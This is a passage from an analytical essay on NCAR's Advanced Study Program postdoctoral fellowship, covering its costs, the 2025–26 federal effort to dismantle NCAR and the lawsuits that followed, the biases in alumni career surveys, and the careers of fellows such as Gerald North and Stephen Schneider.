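The current number is lower. NSF NCAR expected to hire about eight fellows a year in its 2025 call and about seven in its 2026 call, a rate that would put about fourteen in residence. UCAR's *Education, Engagement & Early Career Development*, a staff list from July 2024, included at least nine postdocs in the department that now contains ASP, though some may not have been ASP fellows.

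A cohort of seven is small enough for all the fellows to know each other. But UCAR has 129 member colleges and universities, so even if every fellow left for a different one, ASP would take more than 18 years to send a fellow to each.

NSF NCAR doesn't publish the number of applicants in its call, so the selection rate is unknown. A low rate would leave more room for a selection effect, but a high rate wouldn't rule one out, since a small pool may consist entirely of excellent candidates. NSF NCAR also considers ASP applicants for its other postdoctoral jobs, so some people whom ASP turns down may still work at NCAR. A comparison between fellows and unsuccessful applicants would have to separate the applicants who did so from those who went elsewhere.

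The table combines the stipends in the two calls with the minimum of $3,500 a year for travel and the handbook's maximum of $3,500 for relocation.

| Cost of one fellow over two years | 2025 call | 2026 call |
|---|---:|---:|
| First-year stipend | $80,480 | $82,650 |
| Second-year stipend | $83,270 | $85,520 |
| Travel | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Relocation, at the maximum | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Total | $174,250 | $178,670 |

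At the 2026 figures, seven new fellows a year, with fourteen in residence, cost about $1.25 million a year. Ten new fellows a year would cost nearly $1.8 million. These totals leave out health insurance, retirement contributions, laptops, page charges for publications, supercomputer time, and the salaries of ASP's staff. UCAR pays 10 percent of each employee's salary into a retirement plan, which adds $16,817 over two years and brings the cost of a fellow to about $195,500.

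The mentors' time is harder to estimate. If each host spent two hours a week with a fellow, fourteen fellows would use 28 hours of hosts' time a week, or about 70 percent of a full-time job. NCAR doesn't report how much time hosts spend, and some of it is offset because a host may gain a coauthor whom the division did not have to hire.

The program is cheap by the standards of a national laboratory. The fellows' stipends, travel, relocation and retirement contributions total $1.4 million a year, while UCAR spends nearly $30 million a year on NCAR's supercomputing center in Wyoming. Another organization couldn't necessarily copy ASP for that amount, because the fellows come to use aircraft and computers and to work with several hundred scientists, all of which NSF already pays for. Most of what the fellowship offers would disappear without them.

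### The attempt to break up the center

Since late 2025, it has been uncertain whether NCAR will exist for the full length of a two-year fellowship. Judge R. Brooke Jackson described the events in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2026). On November 19, 2025, officials prepared a memo for the director of the White House budget office, Russell Vought, about breaking up NCAR, either by making some facilities independent or by attaching them to existing institutions. Vought announced the plan on December 16, before anyone had informed NCAR or UCAR, and NSF notified them the next day.

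NSF's January letter gave the public until March 13, 2026, to suggest how to reorganize NCAR's work. On February 12, a month before that deadline, NSF notified NCAR that it had decided to transfer NCAR's supercomputing center. The University of Wyoming was the intended new operator. NSF received about 2,500 responses to its letter and told the court that it had not yet properly considered them.

On March 16, UCAR sued NSF and three other federal agencies (UCAR, 2026). According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of the complaint, UCAR alleged several acts of retaliation, including the transfer, the end of an agreement under which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration paid for climate research, and orders restricting what UCAR and NCAR officials could say in public.

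Jackson granted a preliminary injunction on June 1, which stops the transfer of the supercomputing center while the case continues. NSF had argued that it had not made a final decision and that UCAR was still running the facility. Jackson rejected this, citing NSF's letter and an official's remark that the transfer was "a decision made". He found that UCAR was likely to win its claim that the decision was arbitrary, because NSF had given no reason for it and had ignored its own process for public comment.

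Jackson also discussed possible motives. Internal documents mentioned UCAR's diversity programs and the use of its research to support climate policies, but NSF had never offered these as its reasons. Vought made his announcement the day after President Trump publicly attacked Colorado's governor for refusing to release a former county clerk from prison. Jackson thought that the timing and other federal actions against the state strengthened the inference of retaliation, but he did not make a final finding. The American Institute of Physics reported that NSF declined to comment on the ruling.

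The injunction protects the supercomputing center but not the rest of NCAR. On August 20 the Environmental Defense Fund filed a broader suit against the closure of all of NCAR. The group argues that the administration has no authority to close NCAR (Clark 2026, *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*) and called the plan "politically motivated" (Kusnetz 2026, *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center*).

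UCAR was still managing NCAR for NSF on October 21, according to *UCAR and NSF NCAR researchers honored by AMS and AGU* (Merket, 2026). In November, critics of UCAR started a petition, *Demand Transparency from UCAR on the Dismissal of NCAR Director* (2026), which gives November 13 as the last day of NCAR's director, Everette Joseph. The petitioners think UCAR forced him out, and they complain that his letter about the departure was inconsistent with one from UCAR's president. The petition gives only their side and doesn't establish why he left. His term was supposed to run until February 2029, according to *NSF NCAR Director term extended to 2029* (Snider, 2024).

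The clearest damage so far is the loss of staff. In four months, eight people left the laboratory that works with the supercomputers, and four of them gave uncertainty about the organization's future as one reason. Three important jobs in the user support group remained empty, and UCAR reported that support had suffered badly. Jackson accepted that such specialists are extremely hard to replace. Fellows who run large simulations need that support as much as anyone, and a fellow whose host resigns loses the person meant to guide the project. The number of fellows affected is not known.

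It is also unclear whether ASP appointed any new fellows in 2026. NSF NCAR had promised to make offers by April 2026, in the months after the breakup announcement, for fellowships that would normally start in October. Its next call shows that the program was still recruiting, but doesn't confirm that anyone started in 2026. The call gives the usual number of hires as about seven, down from eight. This small drop could reflect caution or money, or have no particular cause.

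Applicants to the 2026 call can expect offers by April 2027. Most would start that October and finish in October 2029, so they have to decide whether to move to Boulder before they know who will run NCAR or what form it will take.

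## Surveys of former fellows

In January 2017, NCAR's educators reported that almost all the former ASP fellows who answered a survey worked in academia. In January 2024, they put the figure at about half. The two results conflict, and it matters which is more accurate because the founders hoped that people who came to Boulder for a year or two would take what they learned back to universities.

### The 2024 study

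*Improving Postdoctoral Training Programs through Alumni Perspectives and Experiences* (Haacker, Vara and colleagues, 2024), in the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society*, reports the later survey. Several of the seven authors work at NCAR, so the center was largely studying its own program. The study covers career aspirations, job satisfaction, experiences with mentoring, and attitudes toward diversity and inclusion at work. Its abstract gives the main findings but not the number of former fellows invited, the number who answered, the decades they came from or the wording of the questions. Those details would affect how much weight to give almost every finding.

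The paper also reports that job changes and careers outside academia are increasing. This could mean that recent fellows leave academia more often than earlier ones did, or that alumni of all ages now change jobs more often. In the first case, ASP should prepare its fellows for a wider range of first jobs. In the second, a fellow's first job after ASP no longer predicts the rest of their career well, and a program that counts only first jobs will misjudge its results.

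The abstract lists job satisfaction among the study's topics but doesn't give an overall level. The closest finding is that women felt less supported by their employers than men did, both in career growth and in service activities such as mentoring.

Part of that difference could come from career stage. The early cohorts probably included few women, so the female alumni are likely to be younger on average. Suppose 80 percent of senior scientists and 60 percent of junior ones feel supported, whatever their sex. If 70 percent of the men but only 30 percent of the women are senior, 74 percent of the men and 66 percent of the women will feel supported, an eight-point gap due entirely to seniority. Comparing men and women at the same stage would show whether a gap remains, but the abstract doesn't mention such a comparison. Even if seniority explained the whole difference, NCAR would still have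 learned that many of its younger alumni feel poorly supported.

Former fellows of both sexes mentored actively and supported diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) efforts. Women took part in a broader range of DEI activities, and were more likely than men to mentor for altruistic reasons and less likely to do it because their position required it. This difference in motives might partly reflect the kinds of jobs that men and women held, since a professor has to supervise students, while a scientist at a company may mentor only by choice. It also fits the finding about support, because an employer may give little credit for work outside the job description.

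The mentoring matters for the wider field because former fellows who advise university students reach people who have never been to NCAR. But most established scientists mentor someone, so without a comparison group, the finding doesn't show that ASP alumni mentor more than their colleagues do.

### Almost all, or about half

The 2017 figure came from a talk about the skills the atmospheric science workforce needs. The speakers had surveyed professionals in the field, including alumni of two NCAR programs, one for undergraduates and one for postdocs. Among those who answered, almost all the postdoctoral alumni were in academia, while alumni of the undergraduate program were spread across the private sector, government, academia and research.

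There are several possible reasons for the conflict with the 2024 study, and more than one may apply.

One possible explanation is that the survey's organizers didn't look for former fellows who had left the field, such as one who now writes software for a bank. Their answers would be of little use in a survey about skills in atmospheric science, but a study of where ASP alumni ended up would need to include them. The 2017 sample is described as professionals in the field, which suggests that this explains some of the gap, though the organizers may have sent the survey to every former fellow they could find.

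Another is who answered. Suppose an imaginary program has 400 former fellows, and that 200 of them work in academia and 200 have left it. The program sends all of them a questionnaire, and 60 percent of the academics, or 120 people, reply. The result then depends on how many of the others do:

| Response rate among those who left | Replies from those who left | Share of replies from academics |
|---:|---:|---:|
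| 60% | 120 | 50% |
| 20% | 40 | 75% |
| 10% | 20 | 86% |
| 5% | 10 | 92% |

The true share is 50 percent in every row. In general, if *p* is the true share in academia, *a* the response rate among academics and *b* the response rate among everyone else, the survey will show a share of *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). For a given *p*, this depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, so a survey with a high overall response rate can still be misleading if the two groups' rates differ enough.

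For a survey to show 95 percent of former fellows in academia when the true share is half, academics would have to be 19 times as likely to reply as the others. Differences in willingness alone would hardly produce that. But a program also needs a working address for each fellow, and universities list their staff publicly while many companies don't. If the imaginary program could reach 90 percent of its academics and 30 percent of the others, and 60 percent of the academics and 30 percent of the others it reached replied, it would hear from 108 academics and 18 others. Academics would then make up 86 percent of the replies, even though neither the gap in reach nor the gap in reply rates looks extreme by itself.

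*Long-term Impacts of a One-week Professional Development Program for Undergraduate Students* (Sloan, Haacker and Barnes, 2016) reports a survey of people who had attended NCAR's Undergraduate Leadership Workshop. The questionnaire went to 117 of them in November 2015, and 71 responded, a good rate of 61 percent. But the respondents may be a much smaller share of all alumni. The workshop took about twenty students a year and was in its fourteenth year, so it may have had as many as 280 alumni, and 71 is about a quarter of that. The paper gives no reason for surveying only 117.

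They also held three focus groups, with 35 people in all, at the 2015 conference of the American Meteorological Society. Alumni were easy to find there, but anyone who had left the field was unlikely to attend. If NCAR used similar methods to find its former postdocs, the 2017 figure would be heavily skewed toward those who had stayed in the field.

A difference in how the two surveys defined academia could matter just as much. NCAR is not a university, but its scientists publish papers much as professors do, so a former fellow on its staff could reasonably tick "academia" on one questionnaire and "research laboratory" on another. NSF NCAR's *Vital, integrated research in Earth system science* says former fellows hold prominent positions "in the university community or at NSF NCAR", which treats the two as separate. Suppose that half of the alumni worked at universities, 35 percent at NCAR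 and similar laboratories, and 15 percent elsewhere. The share in academia would then be 85 percent if the laboratories were counted and 50 percent if they were not.

Retirement makes the later figure harder to interpret. A fellow who arrived in 1964 at 28 would have been 87 or 88 when the study came out. If a fifth of respondents had retired and were counted in the total, then half of all respondents being in academia would mean that about 63 percent of those still working were. It is unclear from the abstract how the study treated retired people.

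Fellows' careers may also have changed between the two surveys, but this can explain only a small part of the gap. Given NSF NCAR's total of about 600 fellows and the average of ten a year, about 530 people would have held the fellowship by the end of 2016 and another 70 by the end of 2023. If 95 percent of the first 530 had been in academia and stayed there, those 504 people would have made up 84 percent of all alumni, even if none of the 70 newcomers had joined them. For the share to fall to half, about 200 of the 504 would have had to leave academia within seven years. Some of them must have retired, but so many departures would have been conspicuous in such a small field.

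The 2024 figure is better because the study focused on ASP alumni and their careers and was peer reviewed, whereas the 2017 talk was about skills. Most of the gap between the figures probably comes from whom the earlier survey reached and how it defined academia. But "about half" is still a loose estimate. It is probably too high if people outside academia were less likely to answer, and too low as a share of those still working if the total included many retired fellows.

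### Postdocs in other places

Whether half is a lot depends on what other postdocs do. *How well did prior postdoctoral appointments prepare PhDs for their careers* (Zhou, 2022) analyzed survey responses from 1,465 people who had held a postdoctoral position, collected by the Council of Graduate Schools, a US association. The respondents had earned their doctorates at 58 universities, in fields from the humanities to medicine. They answered a first survey between 2017 and 2019, when they were three, eight or fifteen years past the PhD, and a second in 2020.

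Zhou reports the results separately for postdocs at universities and postdocs elsewhere, and leaves out of both groups the people who had done both. In the physical and earth sciences, the category closest to NCAR's, the two groups had very different careers:

| Employer in 2020 | Postdoc at a university (196 people) | Postdoc outside a university (62 people) |
|---|---:|---:|
| University, as faculty | 43% | 15% |
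| University, in another job | 18% | 8% |
| Government | 9% | 32% |
| Nonprofit organization | 6% | 5% |
| Private sector | 24% | 40% |

Counting any university job as academic, 61 percent of the university postdocs and 23 percent of the others had academic jobs, compared with about half of ASP's alumni. The second group looks like the natural comparison because NCAR is outside the universities, and ASP's alumni were about twice as likely as that group to be in academia. That group has only 62 people, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. If they were a random sample, the true share in academia would probably lie between 12 and 33 percent.

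However, the second column includes people who did their postdocs in companies and government agencies, many of whom presumably never wanted a university career. ASP fellows may have more in common with university postdocs, since they define their own projects in a center that universities run. ASP's share in academia is slightly lower than the share in the first column. Whether ASP looks unusually good at sending people to universities therefore depends on the comparison group, and even a favorable comparison could come from a selection effect.

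In the table, 43 percent of the university postdocs had stayed in academia if only faculty jobs count, and 61 percent if all university jobs do. Tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent professorship, are scarcer than faculty jobs as a whole. *Career Development for Geosciences Postdoctoral Researchers* (Haacker, Brinkworth and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2008 National Science Board figure that fewer than a third of science postdocs go on to a tenure-track job. It also cites a finding that 18.6 percent of postdocs in 2013 ended up in private industry, well below the 40 and 24 percent in Zhou's table, though it covers postdocs generally and a different year. A former ASP fellow in academia might be a tenured professor or a research scientist on short grants, and the abstract of the 2024 study doesn't distinguish them.

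The Council's survey also has weaknesses. Its respondents had answered two questionnaires several years apart, so they are probably more attached to their old universities than people who didn't. Zhou doesn't say how many people received the survey. None of the respondents was much more than 18 years past the doctorate in 2020, whereas ASP's alumni go back to the 1960s, when academic careers were different. It would be fairer to compare the respondents only with ASP fellows who finished their doctorates in the same years, which NCAR could presumably do from its own data.

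### Skills that postdocs lack

The surveys' findings on skills are much more consistent. Haacker, Vara and colleagues conclude that future postdocs will need training in leadership, grant writing, DEI and project management, as well as research and teaching. The abstract doesn't make clear whether alumni asked for all of the first four or the researchers inferred some from their answers.

In the 2017 results, alumni of both the undergraduate and the postdoctoral program recommended mathematics, statistics, programming and scientific knowledge of one's own field. They also rated non-technical skills as important, and in some sectors as more important than technical ones. They gave especially high ratings to presentations and professional communication, and also valued collaboration, perseverance and problem solving. For academic careers they added writing proposals and papers. Most of the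 former fellows who answered appear to have been academics, so their answers may be a poor guide to what an oil company or a weather-forecasting business wants.

In the Council's survey, people rated how well their postdoc had prepared them, on a scale from 1 (poorly) to 5 (extremely well). In the physical and earth sciences, the average was 3.9 for analyzing findings critically and 3.8 for applying research methods, but only 2.6 for grant writing and 2.8 for networking. The same people had earlier rated their doctoral programs on 14 of these skills, and the doctoral programs scored higher on every one.

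That result looks worse for postdocs than it is. Postdocs already know how to do research, so they have less left to gain than doctoral students, who start with little research experience and have several years to improve. Respondents also rated the two stages in different years. The low score for grant writing is more concerning because doctoral programs scored only 2.7 on it, which means many scientists reach their first independent job without having learned it at either stage.

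ASP may contribute to this problem, since its rules make it harder for fellows to lead grant proposals and so to practice a skill that alumni consider necessary. Other parts of the program match the alumni's advice better. The fortnightly research reviews train fellows to explain their work, and the committees give them some experience organizing projects and working with colleagues.

NCAR has also added training outside the fellowship's formal requirements. In 2016, with UCAR and a related program, it held a workshop for NSF-funded geoscience postdocs from across the country. Seventy-five postdocs came, and more than 50 scientists, educators and managers spoke or led sessions on subjects including proposal writing, interviews and negotiating an offer. *Supporting Early-Career Researchers in Today's Job Market* (Haacker, Sloan and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day retreat in Breckenridge,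 Colorado, in 2023, where postdocs learned about careers in different sectors and practiced building a supportive network. The retreat was partly a response to the pandemic, which had delayed fieldwork, frozen academic hiring and left people working alone at home. NCAR also started a leadership program for early-career scientists.

Surveys work well for deciding what a program should teach. If many former fellows say they had to learn grant writing too late, NCAR can teach it without first proving what would have happened to them in another postdoc. *Strategies for exposing students to potential careers in the geosciences* (2016) describes how NCAR's educators used surveys of undergraduate and postdoctoral alumni to redesign the undergraduate workshop. Students and postdocs had told the educators that they didn't know what jobs existed outside universities and were afraid of the future, which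 is useful to know even if the sample was unrepresentative. In the redesigned workshop, students met about twenty professionals during the week and presented profiles of their careers at the end.

### What former fellows can't report

Surveys are much weaker evidence of a program's effect on careers. In the Council's survey, former postdocs in the physical and earth sciences rated their postdoc's value in securing later employment at 3.8 out of 5 on average. They thought it helped, but none of them could observe what would have happened without it. Someone who now has a good job may credit the postdoc for it, just as an equally able person who took a job straight after the PhD may credit that decision.

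The evaluation of NCAR's undergraduate workshop goes further than its evidence. Alumni reported whether they agreed with eight statements, all favorable, such as that the workshop had increased their confidence or helped them develop a professional network. From the survey and focus groups, Sloan and colleagues concluded that short, intense programs have a "significant positive impact" without the effort or cost of a full internship. But each student needed a professor's nomination, and each university or college could nominate only one, so many of them would probably have gone into science anyway. The survey also included no interns, so it can't show how much of an internship's benefit a single week provides.

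Former fellows could provide better evidence if NCAR asked what other offers they had when they chose the fellowship and where those offers came from. Fellows usually remember this, even years later. Suppose one fellow turned down a postdoc in atmospheric science at Princeton to come to Boulder, and another, a physicist, turned down a job at an aircraft manufacturer. The first would almost certainly have stayed in the field without ASP, but the second might not have entered it, so he is much stronger evidence that the program enlarged the field. By asking the whole cohort, NCAR could estimate how many fellows resembled the physicist. Memory would distort some answers, but NCAR could reduce this problem by asking new fellows in their first week. The abstracts of the two surveys don't mention any such questions.

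NCAR could also ask each former fellow to name their five most important collaborators and say where they met. If many met in Boulder, that would support the program's claim to create lasting ties, though in a field this small some would have met anyway.

NCAR could also check its survey results by looking up the fellows who didn't reply. It appointed all the fellows, so it should have their names, and university staff pages and published papers would show where many of them went. The surveys' figure of about half working at universities would look reliable if half of a sample of non-respondents did too, but the real share would be well below that if only a tenth did. Former fellows who left research would also be harder to find this way, but a search could put a lower limit on how many had stayed.

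## Career records and oral histories

A questionnaire can show that a former fellow is now a professor, but it seldom shows whether she had another job offer when she took the fellowship, or was already studying the atmosphere before she came to Boulder. Memoirs, obituaries and recorded interviews often include such details, and so give some idea of what particular scientists would have done without the Advanced Study Program (ASP).

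### A physicist's year in Boulder

Gerald North was a physics professor who became a climate scientist at ASP. He first worked in a chemistry laboratory at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, but he was bad at experiments and moved to physics. He earned a doctorate in particle theory from the University of Wisconsin in 1966 and in 1968, when physics jobs were scarce, found one at the University of Missouri–St. Louis. A blogger who took notes on the opening of North's memoir quotes him as "hanging on by my fingernails" in an overcrowded field (yihsuanchen, 2022). He liked teaching but wanted to do influential research and doubted that he could in physics. He had begun reading papers on the atmosphere and had gone to a few conferences when he won a senior fellowship at ASP for his 1974–75 sabbatical.

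Stephen Schneider and Robert Dickinson, two NCAR scientists, were then writing a review of climate modeling that introduced North to the subject. Petr Chylek and James Coakley were writing about a simple kind of climate model, and their draft listed unanswered questions. Mike Wallace, a professor on sabbatical from the University of Washington, was writing a meteorology textbook for physics and chemistry students and asked North to comment on some chapters. North also met Philip Thompson, the program's first head.

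The question he took up was how to solve an energy-balance model, which treats climate as a balance of heat at each latitude. Mikhail Budyko in Leningrad and William Sellers in Arizona had proposed such models a few years earlier. North's version can be written as

*D* d/d*x*[(1 − *x*²) d*T*/d*x*] + *Q S*(*x*) *a*(*x*) = *A* + *BT*

where *T* is temperature and *x* is the sine of the latitude. The first term is the heat that winds and ocean currents bring in from neighboring latitudes, and *D* sets how easily heat moves. The second is the sunlight that the earth absorbs. *Q* is the average sunlight, *S*(*x*) describes how it varies with latitude, and *a*(*x*) is the fraction that the earth doesn't reflect. The right-hand side is the heat that the earth radiates to space, which increases with temperature.

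Ice makes the problem difficult. It reflects sunlight, so a colder planet, which has more ice, absorbs less and becomes colder still. The modeler has to find the temperature and the edge of the ice together. North solved the problem on paper, without a supercomputer. The first term has the same form as one in the quantum theory of the atom, which theoretical physicists learn to handle as students. Thompson's program was meant to draw this kind of result from outsiders, and North produced it within a year.

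North published two papers in 1975, at 37, and NCAR gave them its $500 publication award. Invitations followed, including six weeks on Cape Cod with leading climate scientists and a trip to the Soviet Union with an American delegation in 1976. In an interview with Rorotoko, a website where authors discuss their books, North called the sabbatical "life changing". North (2020), in *From Physics to Climate Science*, also dates his career in the field from that year.

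North gives some of the credit to the state of the field. He cites Paul Dirac's remark that even a second-rate physicist could make a difference in the early days of quantum mechanics, while a first-rate one could make only a second-rate contribution later. If North is right, the same fellowship in a mature field would have done much less for him.

North was already moving toward atmospheric science, so he might have made the switch without NCAR. But he had tenure at a university where he mainly taught, and he found his research problem in an unpublished draft that he would probably not have seen in St. Louis. His case is the strongest evidence here that the program added a researcher to the field. A fellowship for recent PhDs would have excluded him because he had earned his doctorate eight years earlier. NCAR's 1963 proposal for the program left room for older scientists who had had little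 chance to do research, and North's career shows one benefit of that choice.

The planners of the 1950s expected visitors to take home what they had learned. North did go back to his physics department, but in 1978 he left for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where he led the proposal for a satellite that measured tropical rainfall for 17 years after its launch in 1997. The field gained a university professor when he moved to Texas A&M University in 1986, although that was not the university that had given him leave. At Texas A&M he directed the climate research program until 1999 and headed the atmospheric sciences department from 1995 to 2003.

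Wallace is a better example of a visitor who went home. He studied naval architecture before taking his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and he taught at the University of Washington from 1966 until he retired in 2012. He chaired his department there and directed a joint institute on the atmosphere and ocean for 18 years in all. His textbook was presumably *Atmospheric Science: An Introductory Survey*, published with Peter Hobbs in 1977. He had won a major award from the American Geophysical Union in 1972 and would have had much the same career without a year in Boulder, but the visit put him down the hall from a beginner who needed an established teacher.

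### Stephen Schneider

Schneider, who co-wrote the review that North read, came to NCAR in 1972 as an ASP fellow, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Stephen Schneider* (2024). He had wanted to design racing cars when he began studying mechanical engineering at Columbia University. His mentor there, the plasma physicist John Chu, steered him toward simulating fluids by computer, according to NOAA's *Stephen H. Schneider*, a summary of a 2002 interview. For his doctorate he simulated plasmas, which are electrically charged gases.

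Schneider therefore fits the type NCAR wanted, a physicist with computing skills, but he had changed fields before he came. UCAR's obituary, *Stephen Schneider* (2010), traces his interest in climate to a seminar by the climate modeler Joseph Smagorinsky, another by Ishtiaq Rasool of NASA, and the first Earth Day in 1970. After his doctorate in 1971, he worked on greenhouse gases and airborne particles as a postdoc at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, as Stanford University's *Biography* confirms. He would very probably have become a climate scientist without ASP.

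NCAR hired him onto its staff in 1973, after about a year. He helped found its Climate Project, started the journal *Climatic Change* and wrote or co-wrote more than 400 publications. In 1971 he had hypothesized that the climate would cool, which was his best-known early mistake. With better data and models, he and his colleagues found that warming was much more likely.

Schneider returned to ASP in 1980. His exact title is unclear, because the NCAR archives describe him as head of its Visitors Program, while their catalog entry for the 2002 interview, *Schneider, Stephen H., 2002-01-10*, mentions his "tenure as ASP director". He began part-time university work in 1992 and became a professor at Stanford in 1996. For about twenty years, then, the program's best-known fellow strengthened NCAR's own staff rather than linking it to a university.

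Schneider's example also shows why it is hard to add up a program's effects one fellow at a time. He would probably have entered the field anyway, but North might not have if Schneider and Dickinson had not been writing their review in Boulder. Schneider later mentored Linda Mearns, who led ASP's 2014 colloquium on uncertainty. Cliff Mass, now a meteorologist at the University of Washington, credits Schneider with a major influence on his career (Mass, 2010). They met when Mass was a summer intern in scientific computing and NCAR assigned the interns to scientists at random. Mass's internship was not part of ASP, but he met Schneider partly because ASP had brought Schneider to Boulder.

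If NCAR did assign its interns at random, it could have learned how much the scientist they worked with affected their later careers. Interns assigned to Schneider would have been as able on average as those assigned to someone else, so any large difference in their careers would have come from the scientist rather than from selection. With a handful of interns each summer, NCAR would have needed many years to see a difference.

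### The mathematicians and others who came by different routes

North met two mathematicians in Boulder who had moved into the atmospheric sciences, Chuck Leith and Francis Bretherton. Both had made the change elsewhere.

Around 1950, while a graduate student in mathematics, Leith joined a group that measured how well a test had produced the first thermonuclear reaction. The work drew him into computing, he recalled in computer-history.info's *An Interview with Chuck Leith*. Bretherton joined a meteorology club at school and won a scholarship to study mathematics at Cambridge. His early research was on how bubbles move through tubes. He spent 1961–62 as a postdoc at MIT, then returned to Cambridge to start a program in theoretical meteorology, according to Physics Today's *Francis Patton Bretherton*.

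Neither biography mentions an ASP fellowship. NCAR lists applied mathematicians among its fellows, so some must have come through the program. But the careers of the best-documented mathematicians at the center are evidence that people could also enter the field through a postdoc elsewhere or a job in a weapons laboratory.

NCAR also hired scientists without any fellowship. Warren Washington was finishing a doctorate in meteorology at Pennsylvania State University when he went to a meeting in Stanstead, Canada, in the summer of 1963. In an interview published by NOAA (1990), he said that prominent meteorologists there helped him decide what to do next. He joined NCAR that year, became one of its leading climate modelers and was still there in 1990.

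James O'Brien went the other way, from NCAR to a university. He was a weather officer in the US Air Force and earned a doctorate in meteorology at Texas A&M before his postdoc in Boulder. In 1969 he joined Florida State University, where Seymour Hess had once complained about NCAR's recruiting. He became a full professor in 1972 and founded the university's center for ocean and atmosphere studies, COAPS, which praised his commitment to mentoring in its obituary for him. The obituary doesn't mention ASP, but postdocs in the 1960s came to NCAR mainly through the program, so he may well have been one of its first fellows. O'Brien had worked in weather since 1957 and would almost certainly have stayed in the field without NCAR, but his time there may have changed where he worked next and what he knew when he arrived.

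### Later fellows

The careers of later fellows are less well documented because most are still under way. A professor of meteorology at the Naval Postgraduate School in California lists a graduate research fellowship at ASP from 1983 to 1985 and another fellowship from Japan in 1987. In the 1990s he was chief scientist of a Navy research initiative on coastal weather. He lists the ASP fellowship without comment, so it is impossible to tell which of the two, if either, influenced him more.

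In an article UCAR published for the program's fiftieth anniversary, two alumni described what had helped them. Russ Schumacher of Colorado State University credited the program's freedom, which he said put "a lot of power in the hands of a young scientist", and access to senior scientists when he needed them. Mary Hayden, who works on health and climate at NCAR, credited Maura Hagan, the director at the time, who supported her work throughout the fellowship and after both had left the program. Other institutions could copy the freedom by changing their rules, but it is much harder to ensure they have a good director.

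Two recent fellows had studied the atmosphere before they arrived. Jon Martinez won a fellowship in 2020 to continue the work on tropical cyclones that he had begun as a doctoral student at Colorado State (DeLoss 2020, *Jon Martinez awarded prestigious NCAR Advanced Study Program Postdoctoral Fellowship*). His adviser called the program "very selective". William Chapman had two engineering degrees, but he had also earned a doctorate in atmospheric science in 2021. Chapman's résumé (2024) lists him as an ASP fellow from 2022 to July 2023 and then as an NCAR project scientist. For the same months as the fellowship, it also lists a postdoc on a project that applies machine learning to models of the earth system. If he split his time between the two, it would be hard to say which led to the project scientist job.

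Martinez and Chapman are more like O'Brien than North. Two people aren't enough to establish a trend, but the current proposal rules favor applicants like them.

### Whose careers are written down

None of these people left research. Some fellows must have, but they are far less likely to appear in this kind of record. A fellow who went on to manage a factory would have no university page and no obituary from a research center. A historian who relied on biographies would never learn whether he valued his two years in Boulder or thought them a waste of time.

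The joint oral history project of the American Meteorological Society and UCAR has the same gap. It had 107 interviews when the American Meteorological Society (2014) described it as especially rich in scientists who had launched innovative research after the war. That is a sensible way to record the history of a science, but a poor basis for judging a training program, because it overrepresents people who succeeded.

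Success can also change how people explain their careers. The American Institute of Physics (AIP), which has its own interview with Washington, warns that people remember the same event differently and that their memories can change with time. North wrote his memoir more than forty years after his sabbatical, when he knew how well things had turned out. Someone who had spent the same year in Boulder, published nothing and gone back to teaching physics might remember it as a pleasant break.

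Still, some parts of a memoir are more reliable than others. North had little reason to invent his failures in physics, and other records support his dates and jobs. His opinion of what caused his success is weaker evidence than his account of what he was doing beforehand. The same is true of Schneider's 209-page interview transcript, NOAA's *Interview of Stephen H. Schneider* (2002). In it he tells how, as a toddler, he pushed a dresser against his locked bedroom door and climbed the drawers to reach the latch. He adds that his supervisors at NCAR had to put up with the same restlessness. The childhood story is a family legend, but it suggests that a fellowship with few instructions suited him unusually well. Someone who needed more direction might have done badly in it.

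### From stories to numbers

Of the people above, seven certainly held ASP appointments: North, Schneider, the Navy professor, Schumacher, Hayden, Martinez and Chapman. Excluding Martinez, whose award announcement predates his later career, three of the other six took jobs at universities and three at NCAR, though Schneider later left NCAR for Stanford. North also headed a university department. None of the six worked for a company or a weather service, as some of the alumni surveyed by Haacker and colleagues presumably did. Six people are too few to support any estimate, and all of them are easy to find because a university or NCAR has published something about them.

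A proper count would need the names of all the fellows, and NCAR does not break down its published totals by employer. UCAR's claim that more than 500 alumni hold prominent positions seems to be a mistake, since NCAR's *ASP Postdoctoral Fellowship Program* gives that figure for all the fellows the program had sponsored.

UCAR has published the kind of list that ASP needs, for a different fellowship, which NOAA funds for postdocs in climate research. The list names each year's fellows, the university where each took a doctorate and the scientist who hosted them. Four entries from the early 1990s show how much one can learn from it:

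| Fellow | Doctorate | Host institution |
|---|---|---|
| Wieslaw Maslowski | University of Alaska | Naval Postgraduate School |
| Richard Seager | Columbia University | Lamont-Doherty |
| Sabrina Speich | Université Pierre et Marie Curie, Paris | University of California, Los Angeles |
| Duane Waliser | Scripps Institution of Oceanography | University of California, Los Angeles |

Lamont-Doherty is Columbia's earth observatory, so Seager's fellowship kept him at the same university. The other three moved between institutions and may have connected them. A list like this would let a researcher trace every ASP fellow. The list also includes some information about selection, such as the 110 applications from postdocs that the committee reviewed in 1993.

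Even without a roster, we can estimate the largest share of the profession that ASP could have supplied by comparing the number of fellows with the number of atmospheric science doctorates American universities award each year. In the late 1950s they awarded about ten a year, and the departments wanted 50 or 60. If each of UCAR's 129 members now awarded one a year on average, ten ASP fellows would equal about 8 percent of the new doctorates and seven would equal about 5 percent. The actual number of doctorates could be well above or below 129, because some members award none and others award many.

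Most fellows would have been in the field anyway, and the program can't claim them as additions. If one fellow in five resembled North, a program of ten fellows would add two people a year:

| Doctorates a year | Ten fellows, as a share | Seven fellows, as a share | Two added people, as a share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 20% | 14% | 4% |
| 100 | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 200 | 5% | 3.5% | 1% |

The one-in-five figure is only an illustration. Of the seven fellows above, only North clearly changed fields through ASP, but he was famous for it. The shares are also slightly too high if some fellows came from physics or foreign universities, because the first column doesn't include their doctorates.

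Two extra people a year would add up to about 120 over sixty years. That would have mattered a great deal to a profession with about 300 researchers with doctorates in 1958, but it is small for one that trains a hundred or more every year. ASP could plausibly have noticeably affected the field's size in its first decade or two, when it had the fewest fellows, but very little since. Its later effects would have to come from the kind of people it trained and the connections they made.

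### The "web" between NCAR and the universities

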